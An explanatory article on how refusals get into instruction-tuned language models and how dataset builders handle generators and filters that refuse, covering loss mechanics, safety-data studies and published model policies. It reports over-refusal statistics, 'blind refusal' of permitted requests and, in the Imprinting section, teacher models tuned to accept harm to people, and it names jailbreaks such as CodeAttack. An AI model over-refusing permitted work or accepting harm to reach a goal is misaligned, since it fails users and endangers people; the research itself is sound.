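# How refusals enter instruction-tuned models, and how dataset builders handle a generator that refuses

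## What refusals, instruction data and system prompts are

Instruction tuning trains a language model to act as an assistant, using examples of requests paired with good responses. Some of those responses are refusals, from which the model learns to decline unsafe, biased or unethical requests. People used to write most of these examples, but other language models now write many of them. These models sometimes refuse to do so, which leaves a dataset with missing rows, half-filled rows and rows whose response is an unwanted refusal.

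A row is one training example. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) writes it as a triple (S, I, O) of system prompt, input and output. The system prompt gives the model a role, rules or background before the conversation starts, the input is usually a user's request, and the output is the model's response. For example, a builder might want a dataset that teaches refusal to include a row whose system prompt describes a writing assistant for a greeting-card company and limits jokes to fifty words. The request is "write a joke that demeans an ethnic group". The response declines in one sentence, explains in a second that such a joke encourages contempt for people because of their origins, and offers a joke about family dinners instead.

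Suppose the builder asks a language model to write all three parts. This model is the generator, and the model later trained on the finished row is the target model. To get the request, the builder asks the generator for examples of things a user should not ask for. The generator may comply, or it may treat this as a demand for racist material and refuse, which leaves no request and therefore no row. To get the system prompt, the builder shows the generator the request and asks for a suitable role and rules. The offensive request can trigger a refusal even if the role is harmless, such as a greeting-card assistant. The row then has an empty system prompt or, if nobody checks, an apology in the system prompt field.

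A dataset builder wants a refusal only in the response field, and only for some requests. If the user had asked for an affectionate joke about her own grandmother's cooking, the same refusal would be a defect.

### From pretrained model to assistant

*Large Language Models Post-training* (Tie, 2025) divides language model training into two stages. Pretraining on huge amounts of unlabelled text gives the model general knowledge of language and the world. Post-training, which includes instruction tuning, then adapts the model to particular tasks and to what users want.

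A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is a different skill from answering. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) gave tasks described in plain words to GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter pretrained model, and found that it "basically cannot follow human instructions at all". It usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. On 119 unfamiliar tasks, it scored 6.8 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. After instruction tuning, it scored 39.9. GPT-3 had written nearly all of the tuning examples itself, so the gain can hardly have come from new knowledge. The examples seem mostly to have taught it what an answer looks like.

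Von Recum and colleagues trace refusals to instruction tuning and to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a further round of post-training guided by people's preferences between answers. Instruction tuning makes the words of each example response more probable after its request, whether the response fulfills the request or refuses it.

### System prompts and defaults

The system prompt is the developer's part of the row. *SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as instructions that set the model's role, context, guidelines or output format in advance. It can also include safety rules, such as a ban on offensive content. Some refusals depend entirely on the system prompt, so a model cannot learn them from rows without one. For example, a model may refuse a harmless question about football because the system prompt limits it to career advice.

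A system prompt influences a model's responses but doesn't guarantee that they follow its rules. Qin and colleagues tested 16 models on 500 system prompts, each with five turns of conversation. GPT-4o's responses met every relevant rule in 76.4% of turns, and those of the much smaller Qwen2-7B did so in 26.9%. Both models date from 2024, but the gap between them suggests that following a system prompt is a distinct skill that a model needs examples to learn.

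Most public instruction datasets have no system prompts, according to von Recum and colleagues. *RNR* (2024) points out that others repeat one fixed sentence in every row, such as "You are a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant." A generic sentence like this is a default system prompt. It fits nearly any request and gives the model almost no guidance about any particular one, so it is a convenient filler when a generator fails to supply a specific prompt.

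### What counts as a refusal

A refusal is a response that declines all or part of a request. A reply that summarises an article but omits the instructions for making a weapon is a partial refusal, which is easy to overlook because most of the reply is helpful. Full refusals tend to open with a refusal statement, which declines the request, followed by a rationale, which explains why. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) searched for stock refusal phrases in a sample of 256 examples from a widely used safety dataset by Bianchi and colleagues, and most of the refusals followed this pattern.

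The reason for a refusal matters more to a builder than its wording. Von Recum and colleagues separate replies that mean "I should not" from those that mean "I cannot". The demeaning joke is a should-not case, because they class racist material as not safe for work. The cannot cases are unrelated to ethics. A text-only model cannot draw a picture, and no model can fix a bug in a program that the user has not provided. A model may also lack the skill for a calculation, or the question may contradict itself. The two groups overlap, since a text-only model asked for a graphic image has both kinds of reason to decline.

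In safety work, "refusal" on its own normally means a should-not reply rather than a cannot reply. A dataset builder still has to tell the two apart, because "I can't help with that" could be either, and they need different fixes. The builder can deal with a cannot reply by supplying the missing program, using a better generator or removing the request. *Self-Instruct* removed such requests in advance by filtering out instructions with words such as "image" or "graph", because language models of the time usually could not process images or graphs. For a should-not reply, the builder has to decide whether the target model should refuse the request too.

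Over-refusal, also called false refusal or exaggerated safety, is the refusal of a request that the policy permits. Von Recum and colleagues write r(S, I, O) = 1 when the output O, given system prompt S and request I, is a refusal, and 0 when it is not. Their function r̂(S, I) predicts from the system prompt and request alone whether a refusal should occur. If the builder's policy sets r̂, over-refusal is the case r = 1 and r̂ = 0, and harmful compliance is the case r = 0 and r̂ = 1.

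Von Recum and colleagues left r̂ outside their study, arguing that such judgements vary with culture, law and personal outlook. That limit is sensible for a study of classification, but a dataset builder has to decide what the policy permits before anyone can count over-refusals. The hard cases are look-alike requests, which are permitted but share words or a topic with a harmful request. For example, "Explain why jokes about ethnic groups cause offence" shares most of its vocabulary with a request for such a joke.

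### How models came to write the data

Instruction data written by people is expensive and, according to Wang and colleagues, lacks variety because people tend to write the same popular kinds of task. For *Self-Instruct*, they had GPT-3 expand 175 hand-written tasks into about 52,000 instructions, then tuned the same model on them. A few months later, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) simplified the method for *Alpaca* and used a stronger generator, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They produced 52,000 rows for less than $500 and used them to tune a small model from Meta. For *Orca*, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues (2023) collected 5 million responses from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4. They drew the system prompt for each row from 16 they had written by hand, one of which was empty.

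The first of these projects used GPT-3 as its generator, a pretrained model that had never gone through the stage at which models learn to refuse. *Alpaca* and *Orca* used finished assistants, which already had a set style and refused some requests. Training makes the target model more likely to produce the words of the response, so it learns the generator's style and refusals along with the content.

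Some of those habits are harmless. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, as were those of text-davinci-003. A stranger case appears in *RNR*, whose pipeline used Anthropic's Claude 2 to write both system prompts and responses for training Meta's Llama 2. The paper prints three randomly picked training rows. In one, the system prompt sets up an "AI Journalist Assistant" and the response opens with the introduction "My name is Claude", though neither the system prompt nor the request called for that name. A Llama model trained on enough such rows will learn to call itself Claude too.

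Style also seems to pass from model to model more easily than ability. Mukherjee and colleagues evaluated Vicuna, a model tuned on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Vicuna retained 92% of ChatGPT's quality when GPT-4 judged its answers, but only 64% on professional and academic exams and 48% on a set of hard reasoning problems. If refusals behave likewise, a target model will learn to apologise sooner than it learns when to do so. The evidence from answer length, a borrowed name and exam scores is indirect, but this possibility is a good reason to look at what a generator refused before training on its output.

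### Three events that look like a missing row

A pipeline's coverage gap is the set of requests for which it failed to produce the kind of row the builder wanted. An empty or useless field in the output file can come from a refusal by the generator, a filter that the provider runs around the generator, or a technical fault, and the file may look the same in all three cases.

When the generator refuses, it writes the refusal as ordinary text. The program that called it receives a complete, successful response, and only the text shows that the row is a failure. OpenAI's Structured Outputs, a feature that makes a model fill in a fixed set of fields, partly solves this by letting a program detect safety refusals without searching the text for apologies.

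The provider's filter is separate software that relies on guard models, which are classifiers that label requests or responses as safe or unsafe (other guard models label responses as refusal or compliance). Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers for Azure OpenAI that check both the prompt and the completion for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade each on four levels of severity. Hate includes content about race and ethnicity, so the filter may well block the request for a demeaning joke. If the filter blocks the prompt, the call fails with an error. If it blocks the completion, the call succeeds but usually returns no text.

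When Anthropic's classifiers block a request, by contrast, the request returns a normal response whose stop reason, the field that records why the output ended, is "refusal", according to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* adds that the response names the policy area concerned. Counting refusals by this label would probably miss those that Claude writes in its own words, because the label records the classifier's decision and Claude's own refusals should end like any other finished answer.

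The same joke request can therefore appear as an error with one provider and as a success with another, and a builder who watches only the error rate will miss most of the second provider's refusals. Filters can also cut a response off partway. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that do this during streaming, and Microsoft warns of occasional partial results. When Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, so a prompt that failed in one run may succeed in the next.

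| What happened | What the program receives | Where the trace is |
|---|---|---|
| Generator declines in words | Successful response with full text | Usually only in the text |
| Microsoft's filter blocks the prompt | Error 400 | Error code "content_filter" |
| Microsoft's filter blocks the completion | Successful response, usually without text | Finish reason "content_filter" |
| Anthropic's classifier declines | Successful response | Stop reason "refusal" |
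| Claude's output reaches the length limit | Successful response, cut short | Stop reason "max_tokens" |
| Too many calls, or a server fault | Error 429 or 500 | Error code |

Some outputs have technical faults unrelated to safety. An output may reach a length limit and stop mid-sentence. Claude sometimes returns an empty answer with a normal stop reason, typically after it has used a tool. A complete output can also be wrong. In *Self-Instruct*, one researcher checked 200 rows generated by GPT-3 and found that 92% had a valid instruction, 58% had an acceptable output, and 54% were sound in every part. Current generators do far better than GPT-3, but a pipeline that makes millions of rows will still collect many bad ones.

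A script written to parse a role followed by a numbered list of rules cannot parse "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", so it may log the refusal as a formatting error. If the builder then just reruns the request, the generator may well refuse again, and the requests dropped from the dataset will be the sensitive ones.

A builder first sets the policy, which covers the requests the target model should refuse and how it should word those refusals. The builder then counts the refusals in the generated data, finds the gaps and repairs the responses. They also fill empty system prompt fields with a default and balance harmful requests with permitted ones that look similar. Finally, they test the trained model and trace any failures to particular rows in the dataset.

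## How training examples teach a model to refuse

Instruction tuning has no separate procedure for refusals. It trains the target model to predict the words of every response in the same way, whether the response is a refusal to give burglary instructions or an explanation of how hurricanes form. Anything the model learns about harm is a by-product of learning to predict those words.

### What the loss rewards

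Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the responses in the dataset. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, write it for a dataset D that mixes general rows with safety rows, in which refusals follow harmful requests. Spelled out token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), the loss is

The training dataset, D = D(general) ∪ D(safety), combines general examples with safety examples. Each example pairs a prompt x with a response made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, and training minimizes the same loss on both kinds: L = −E[ log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ]. Here π is the probability the model assigns to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and E is the average over D. Minimizing L makes the model more likely to produce the responses in the dataset, so when a safety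 example's response is a refusal, the model learns to refuse that prompt.

Here x is the request, including any system prompt, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the response, and π is the probability the model assigns to each token given everything before it. E is the average over the rows of D. The formula has no term for harm, and a safety row counts the same as any other row.

Suppose a model asked to "Write a guide to breaking into a house" would begin its answer with "I'm" only 1% of the time. If the row's response starts with that word, the token adds 4.6 to the loss, the negative logarithm of 0.01. After "I'm sorry, but I", the model may already assign "cannot" a probability of 90%, so that token adds only 0.1. The opening words therefore get most of the correction. After enough such rows, they become the likely start of an answer to this kind of request, and the rest of the refusal is already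 likely to follow them.

Instruction-tuned models often start their refusals with the same words. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, collected answers to 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless instructions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct began half of its answers to the harmful instructions with "I cannot provide information". The most common opening among answers to the harmless instructions appeared about 1% of the time.

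In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained one model to answer every harmful request with the same refusal, and another to answer with the same fluent but unrelated sentence. Within about 100 training steps, both models reproduced their sentence almost perfectly, even for harmful requests they had not seen. A high refusal rate on new requests is therefore weak evidence that a model understands what is wrong with them. The model may have learned only to roughly detect harmful requests and respond with a stock sentence.

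Refusal has to spread beyond the training requests to be of any use, and Lu and colleagues describe how it does so. When training raises the probability of response y after request x, the change after a different request x′ is roughly

ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x).

K measures how similarly the model's outputs for the two requests depend on its weights. If K is large, adjusting the weights for one request also changes the answer to the other. Harmful requests are very similar to one another by this measure, so a thousand example refusals can teach the model to refuse many more than a thousand requests.

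Look-alike requests are also close to harmful ones. Lu and colleagues followed 25 harmful, 25 look-alike and 25 ordinary requests through training, and the similarity between the harmful and look-alike groups stayed high throughout. Tuning made the model refuse more but didn't help it separate the two groups. In a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probability of refusing even ordinary requests rose to about 10% during the early and middle parts of training.

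### How many refusals it takes

The standard experiment on the size of the safety set comes from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023). At the time, open models such as Alpaca followed harmful instructions about as readily as harmless ones. The researchers read 50 answers to malicious instructions from a LLaMA model tuned only on Alpaca data and judged 44 of them unsafe.

"Safety-Tuned LLaMAs" built its safety examples from 2,000 questions in an Anthropic dataset in which hired workers had tried to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a safe response to each question and turned the question into an instruction, so that "How do I break into a house?" became "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." Most of the responses were refusals, which are usually unwanted in a generator's output but were wanted here. The researchers reviewed the responses by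 hand, then added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 general ones from Alpaca. They tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on the mixtures.

Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety rows, as measured by both a scoring model that Bianchi and colleagues trained and OpenAI's moderation classifier. Between 500 and 1,000 rows, or 2% to 5% of the mixture, were enough to reduce it substantially. General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, LLaMA 7B scored 77.16 without safety rows and 77.09 with 2,000.

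Safety examples also made models refuse harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues tested 50 prompts from an early version of XSTest, a collection of look-alike requests, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" With 2,000 safety rows in the training data, about 9% of the mixture, more than half of the model's answers showed exaggerated safety. The test was small, but Lu and colleagues saw the same pattern in newer models. After training on 20,000 Alpaca rows and 1,000 refusals from GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B refused over 90% of harmful prompts, and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 75%, while refusals of look-alike requests passed 20%.

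The form of the training requests also mattered. Models trained on the original questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same questions rewritten as instructions. A builder whose safety examples are all questions can therefore expect weaker refusals when users give commands.

Bianchi and colleagues also found that a model could answer safely when asked about a harmful claim but still argue for the claim when instructed to. Even the model trained without safety rows gave a safe answer when asked whether it thought violence against women was a migrants' issue, but it tended to comply when told to write a reason why it was. The model could apparently recognize some objectionable content before it was trained to refuse, and the safety rows trained it to use that ability to respond differently.

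### Learning to refuse without seeing a request

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested this idea by deleting the requests from the training data. In their method, response tuning, each row contains only a marker for the assistant's turn and the response. The loss is the one above without x, so the model learns what an assistant's responses look like but not which response belongs to which request.

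The researchers added 100, 200 or 500 refusals from the data of Bianchi and colleagues to 1,000 responses from an ordinary instruction dataset, choosing refusals that stated a reason. They then gave the trained models harmful instructions from four test sets. A larger Llama model judged whether each answer was a refusal, and it was correct on 98% of the 120 examples used to check it.

Models trained on refusals declined far more harmful requests than models that were not. Their refusal rates approached those of models trained on complete pairs, though they needed more refusals to do so. The two groups wrongly refused look-alike requests at similar rates. This implies that the pretrained models could already recognise many harmful requests and needed only to learn that refusing was a possible answer.

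One objection is that the responses still revealed much about the missing requests. A refusal such as "I cannot provide information that goes against the law, including breaking into someone's house" reveals most of the request. The model may have learned a policy from the reasons given in such refusals and matched it to new requests by topic. This objection narrows the finding but doesn't overturn it, because the model still needed knowledge from pretraining to make the match. An and colleagues also got similar results without training. They prompted two pretrained models with a few sample responses, one of them a refusal. Omitting the requests that went with those responses made little difference to how well the models handled safe and unsafe instructions.

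The experiment suggests that stray refusals in a dataset can also harm a model's responses to other requests. If a model can learn to refuse from responses alone, then a refusal paired with a harmless cooking request teaches it a wrong answer to that request and probably makes it more likely to refuse in general.

### Refusing at the start or not at all

Most safety training examples put the apology first, so the model learns where to refuse as well as how to word the refusal. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan et al., 2024) calls this refusal position bias. Yuan and colleagues ran 800 queries from six kinds of attack against Llama 3 models and recorded where words such as "sorry" appeared. With the 8-billion-parameter model, 478 responses had a refusal word in the first five tokens and 2 had one later. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 441 and 2.

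If every refusal in the dataset starts at the first token, no row shows an answer that begins helpfully and then stops. The loss therefore gives the model no signal to refuse at the fiftieth token, whatever it has written by then. An attacker who can get the first few words of compliance has overcome most of the protection. In CodeAttack, for example, the model receives a program to complete, and the harmful request emerges only as the code grows, so the model has little reason to refuse at the first token.

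Yuan and colleagues' remedy, decoupled refusal training, requires both a safe response r and a harmful response h for each harmful request q. It adds two terms to the loss:

−log π(r | q, h₁, …, hₖ) − Σₜ log π("sorry" | q, h₁, …, hₜ₋₁).

The first term trains the model to continue with the safe response after a harmful response is cut off at a random point. The second trains it to produce "sorry" as the next token at every position in the harmful response. The harmful tokens serve only as context and add nothing to the loss, so the model does not learn to write them.

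The training set combined 3,000 of these safety examples with 60,000 general ones. For Llama 3 70B, the average attack success rate (the share of attacks that drew a harmful answer) was 8.8%, compared with 70.6% after ordinary safety tuning. The average helpfulness score was nearly the same, at 81.4 compared with 81.9.

The second term accounted for most of the improvement against CodeAttack, the hardest attack. CodeAttack succeeded 86% of the time after ordinary tuning, 88% with the first term alone, 28% with the second alone, and 21.5% with both. The first term apparently gave the model too little practice, because it trains only one switch per example, whereas the second trains a switch at every token.

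The method raised refusals of look-alike requests from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 permitted look-alike rows to the training data brought the rate back down to 18.0%. The method also requires harmful responses. Yuan and colleagues generated theirs with a Llama model they had tuned to be malicious, and a builder whose generator refuses to write them will have a gap in this part of the data.

### Teaching "I cannot" and "I should not" in order

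Many datasets also include refusals for lack of knowledge, so that the model admits it cannot answer a question about an invented person. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, tested how these refusals interact with safety refusals during training. They tuned separate copies of three finished assistants on a knowledge-refusal set, a safety-refusal set, one set followed by the other (in both orders), and the two sets shuffled together. The safety set was designed to teach refusals of harmful requests and discourage refusals of harmless ones.

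The table gives their percentages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, GSM8K is a set of school math problems, and AdvBench is a set of harmful requests.

| Tuning | MMLU correct | GSM8K correct | AdvBench refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 62.90 | 65.50 | 21.35 | 26.40 |
| Knowledge refusals only | 65.51 | 42.30 | 31.35 | 59.60 |
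| Safety refusals only | 57.36 | 50.34 | 64.81 | 12.40 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 61.84 | 66.57 | 69.42 | 15.20 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 46.64 | 35.31 | 95.38 | 74.80 |
| Both shuffled together | 55.38 | 52.28 | 70.77 | 16.00 |

Safety-first training lowered Llama's scores by about 16 points on MMLU and 30 on GSM8K, whereas knowledge-first training left both close to the original. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B also lost more on MMLU with safety first, though their losses were smaller than Llama's. Gemma fell from 71.18 to 60.29 with safety first and to 69.63 with knowledge first.

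Son and colleagues suggest that safety training followed by knowledge training suppresses answering in general, and their measurements of the models' internal activity make this plausible. For each kind of refusal, they computed the average difference in activity between refused requests and matched requests that the model answered. The two differences pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most (1 would mean the same direction). Training one kind of refusal is therefore likely to affect the other.

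In the table's single-stage rows, training on knowledge refusals alone more than doubled Llama's refusals of harmless XSTest prompts, while training on safety refusals alone halved them. Part of the explanation therefore seems to be simply that the set used last had more influence on this behaviour. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the MMLU score was lower after safety-first training than after training on either set alone.

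Knowledge-first training was the better compromise, but the resulting model failed to refuse about 31% of AdvBench requests, compared with under 5% for the opposite order. The experiment used only one pair of training sets, and results might differ with a safety set that has no harmless examples. Many builders would shuffle the two sets together by default. The model trained that way refused few harmless prompts but lost 7.5 points on MMLU, so combining two sound refusal sets in one run can still harm a model.

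### Refusals that nobody planned

A target model can learn to refuse from data that nobody wrote for safety. Vicuna, which was tuned on users' conversations with ChatGPT, refuses to answer "how can I kill someone". Bianchi and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the conversations, which included some of ChatGPT's refusals. This gave Vicuna some protection, but its refusals also followed ChatGPT's policy and repeated ChatGPT's mistakes.

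Changing particular responses also shows their effect. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes an experiment on OLMo2-7B, an open model, in which researchers identified the training examples with the most influence on refusal and rewrote their responses. Rewriting them to favour refusal made the model refuse substantially more on several safety tests, and rewriting them to discourage refusal made it much less safe. The increase in refusals again came with more refusals of harmless XSTest prompts.

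Deleting every apology may not remove all of a generator's influence. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal. They had both versions answer the same science and mathematics questions and kept only the correct answers. The training data contained no harmful requests and no refusals.

Smaller models trained on these answers still picked up their teacher's tendency. In scenarios where an AI manager could reach its goal by harming someone, a Qwen2.5-7B model avoided the harm 59% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the other. The two teachers would have chosen different words at only about 2% of positions. Excluding those positions from the loss narrowed the gap but did not close it. With teachers from the Mistral family, the effect was weaker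 and less consistent.

This experiment could not show whether a tendency to refuse passes through ordinary answers, because the teachers barely differed in how often they complied with harmful requests. On HarmBench, one of the two tests of compliance, the cautious version of Qwen3-32B complied with 5.0% of requests and the other version with 5.5%. Neither the teachers nor their students showed a consistent difference on the two tests. Dataset builders have good evidence for removing unwanted refusals from the response field, but so far they can only suspect that the remaining answers also teach a model to refuse.

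### Refusal data in pretraining

A model easily loses refusals that it learned only in instruction tuning. Zhang and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-7B on refusals that addressed the particular request, which held up better in their tests than stock sentences. Even so, the model's rate of harmful answers to harmful prompts rose from 29% to 59% after further tuning. This matters to anyone who publishes a model for others to adapt, because further tuning can weaken refusals even when the new data contains nothing harmful.

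In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to make safety last by adding it to the pretraining data. They scored web text from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and turned text that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why. They replaced labels such as "User" and "Assistant" with personal names and occupations so that the refusals came from many kinds of speaker.

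One study trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different data mixtures and gave them all safety tuning. It then tuned them on harmless mathematics problems and measured the attack success rate, which was 38.8% for models trained on unfiltered web text. Keeping only the safest text raised the rate to 43.8%, perhaps because a model trained without harmful material cannot recognise it. Adding rewritten versions of moderately harmful text, with explanations of the harm, gave 33.6%. Adding refusal conversations lowered this to 25.1%, and adding essays on why the requests were wrong lowered it to 20.0%.

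Adding refusals to the rewritten text reduced attacks by another 8.5 points, though the experiment did not measure the effect of refusals alone. The poor result for the safest text fits the findings of An and colleagues. If tuning mainly attaches a response to knowledge from pretraining, removing that knowledge leaves refusals with less to attach to.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that including safety data from the start of pretraining, or from 20% of the way through, slightly improved compliance with harmless requests under ordinary text generation and had little effect on general ability. Few builders of instruction datasets can pretrain their own model, but they can test how well refusals survive in the available pretrained models before choosing one.

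### Learning from comparisons

Instruction tuning uses one response per request, so it can't show the model that another response would have been better. The model learns to reproduce a curt "No" in the same way as a refusal that suggests a legal alternative. Preference training adds a comparison between responses. In direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training, each row has a preferred and a rejected response to the same request, and training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

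Either people or a model with written instructions can choose the preferred response. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges pairs of responses against a list of principles, and its choices become training data. The builder can change what counts as a good refusal by editing a principle, without writing new refusals.

Zhang and colleagues used scores instead of written principles. They sampled several responses from the model they were training and gave each a helpfulness score r and a harm score c, where a negative c means safe. Among the safe responses, they preferred the one with the lowest product r × c. For example, a curt refusal with r = −1 and c = −4 has a product of 4, while a useful warning with r = 2 and c = −3 has a product of −6. They would therefore prefer the warning, even though the refusal is slightly safer. Selecting responses this way discourages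 bare refusals, which ordinary instruction tuning would copy.

Training on comparisons does not solve every problem with supervised refusals. When Yuan and colleagues applied direct preference optimization to the same safe and harmful responses they used for decoupled training, it reduced the success of most attacks but did not help against CodeAttack. Tang and Yen found that preference training made their student models avoid harm more often, whereas supervised safety tuning made them avoid it less. Students of the harm-accepting teacher still differed from students of the original model, so later training did not fully erase the teacher's influence.

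### Reasoning before a refusal

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives a builder another place to teach refusal. *STAR-S* (2026) trains a model on its own reasoning about a set of safety rules. A moderation model keeps only the examples that end in refusal of a harmful request or compliance with a harmless one. The loss then covers both the reasoning and the answer:

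L = −E[ log p(z, y | x, ẑ) ],

where x is the request, ẑ is the beginning of a flawed line of reasoning, z is the sound reasoning that follows and y is the answer. As in decoupled refusal training, the flawed text is only context, and the model learns to recover from it. Rows of this kind show why a request falls under a rule, which an apology alone cannot do.

Reasoning can also undermine refusals. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tested versions of DeepSeek-R1 with reasoning switched on and off. The models were much safer with it off. They could evidently identify harmful requests, but often failed to refuse them when reasoning was on.

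Chen and colleagues therefore trained the decision to come first. They recorded which requests a safe model refused, such as the same model with reasoning off, and taught a small classifier to predict those decisions. During tuning, a temporary component had to predict the classifier's verdict from the main model's internal state before any reasoning began. The full loss was

L = L(task) + λ L(align),

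where L(task) is the usual loss on responses, L(align) is the error in predicting the verdict, and λ sets its weight. The rows themselves showed direct refusals for harmful requests and full reasoning for harmless ones.

On StrongReject, a set of 313 prompts that violate common policies, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model failed to refuse 66.0% of the prompts before this training and 5.4% after it. When trained with SafeChain, an earlier method that tunes a model on examples of safe reasoning, the same model failed to refuse 45.2%. Scores on mathematics and science tests stayed close to those of the original models.

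These results favour deciding early whether to refuse, whereas Yuan and colleagues had criticised ordinary safety tuning for making that decision too early, from the request alone. The two studies deal with different failures. Chen and colleagues tested requests that were harmful from the start, even if an attacker had disguised the harm, and a model that reasoned first could use that reasoning to justify complying. In CodeAttack, the harmful request takes shape during the answer, so a model that decides only once, before writing anything, could still miss it.

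## Deciding which requests to refuse and how to word the refusal

Dataset builders need to decide which requests the target model should refuse, and what it should write when it does, before they generate data. If a generator apologizes instead of writing a requested racist joke, a builder who wants the target model to decline such requests can use the apology as a training example, but a builder collecting examples for a hate-speech filter still needs the joke.

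### Unsafe, biased and unethical requests

A request is unsafe if fulfilling it could lead to injury or other serious damage. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. One prompt is a question about where to stab someone to paralyse them, which almost any builder would want a model to refuse. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* opens with a harder case, in which a user asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user could be preparing a Fourth of July show, doing a school project or building a bomb, and the wording of the request would be the same in each case. OpenAI calls such requests dual-use.

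A biased request asks the model to demean people or treat them worse because of the group they belong to. A request for a joke that demeans an ethnic group is a clear case. A request for 200 insulting comments about that group to train a filter against them is disputed. The purpose is good, but a harasser could use the same comments, and the model cannot check who is asking. A builder might reasonably permit this request for a moderation company's internal model and refuse it for a public chatbot.

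Many requests mention prejudice without asking the model to express any. "Where did the stereotype that people from that country are lazy come from?" calls for an explanation, which has to state the stereotype. "Is this comment prejudiced?", followed by an insult, calls for a label, and the only offensive words in the row are the ones the user pasted in. "Explain why people from that country are lazy", however, asks the model to support a demeaning claim. A labeller following a policy that simply bans racist content could refuse all three. It works better to consider what the response would add, which is a new demeaning claim only in the last case. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) also favours answering questions about prejudice, since it commits the company to "intellectual freedom to explore, debate, and create" alongside guardrails against real harm.

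A request can be unethical even if it threatens no one's physical safety and targets no group, such as a request for a message to trick an elderly relative out of her savings. People often disagree about requests to get around a rule. Li and colleagues cite research on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people evade a rule whether it is just, unjust or absurd. A tenant who wants to dry her washing on the balcony despite the landlord's ban probably deserves an answer. Someone trying to read a banned newspaper might too, even though doing so is illegal.

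Legality is therefore a poor substitute for ethical judgement, and it varies from place to place. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version of OpenAI's behaviour policy, included a rule to comply with applicable laws and a note that legality can depend on where the developer and user are.

Models refuse more consistently in some areas than in others. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, they declined 95% of the prompts about violent crimes but only 47% of those about specialised advice, which covers fields such as medicine and law. A builder can expect to spend most of the policy work on areas like specialised advice.

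### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

Few builders need to write a policy from scratch, because two of the largest developers publish theirs. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. It wants models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don’t explicitly address", according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the new version's five underlying values is harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this value as respect for firm safety boundaries combined with attention to the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Developers direct their applications and users direct the model's work, both within boundaries that OpenAI sets.

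The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), lists red-line principles for all of the company's models, beginning with a ban on using them to "facilitate critical and high severity harms" such as acts of violence. The stabbing request falls under that ban. The firework question does not clearly fall under it, so a model has to weigh the likely consequences of answering.

This layered arrangement affects which rows a builder needs. If nobody may override a rule, the dataset should show the model refusing even when the system prompt tells it to comply. If a developer may change a rule, the dataset needs the same request under different system prompts, with different responses. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a policy that depends on the user's age. Since December 2025, the company's principles for users aged 13 to 17 have required models to refuse violent or sexualised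 immersive roleplay, among other things. To teach a rule like that, a builder has to include the user's age in the row, most naturally in the system prompt.

*Claude's Constitution* describes the values and character that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic calls it "the final authority on our vision for Claude". Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read, and used words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts. OpenAI sets out who may instruct the model and within what limits, whereas Anthropic relies more on the character of the model making the decision.

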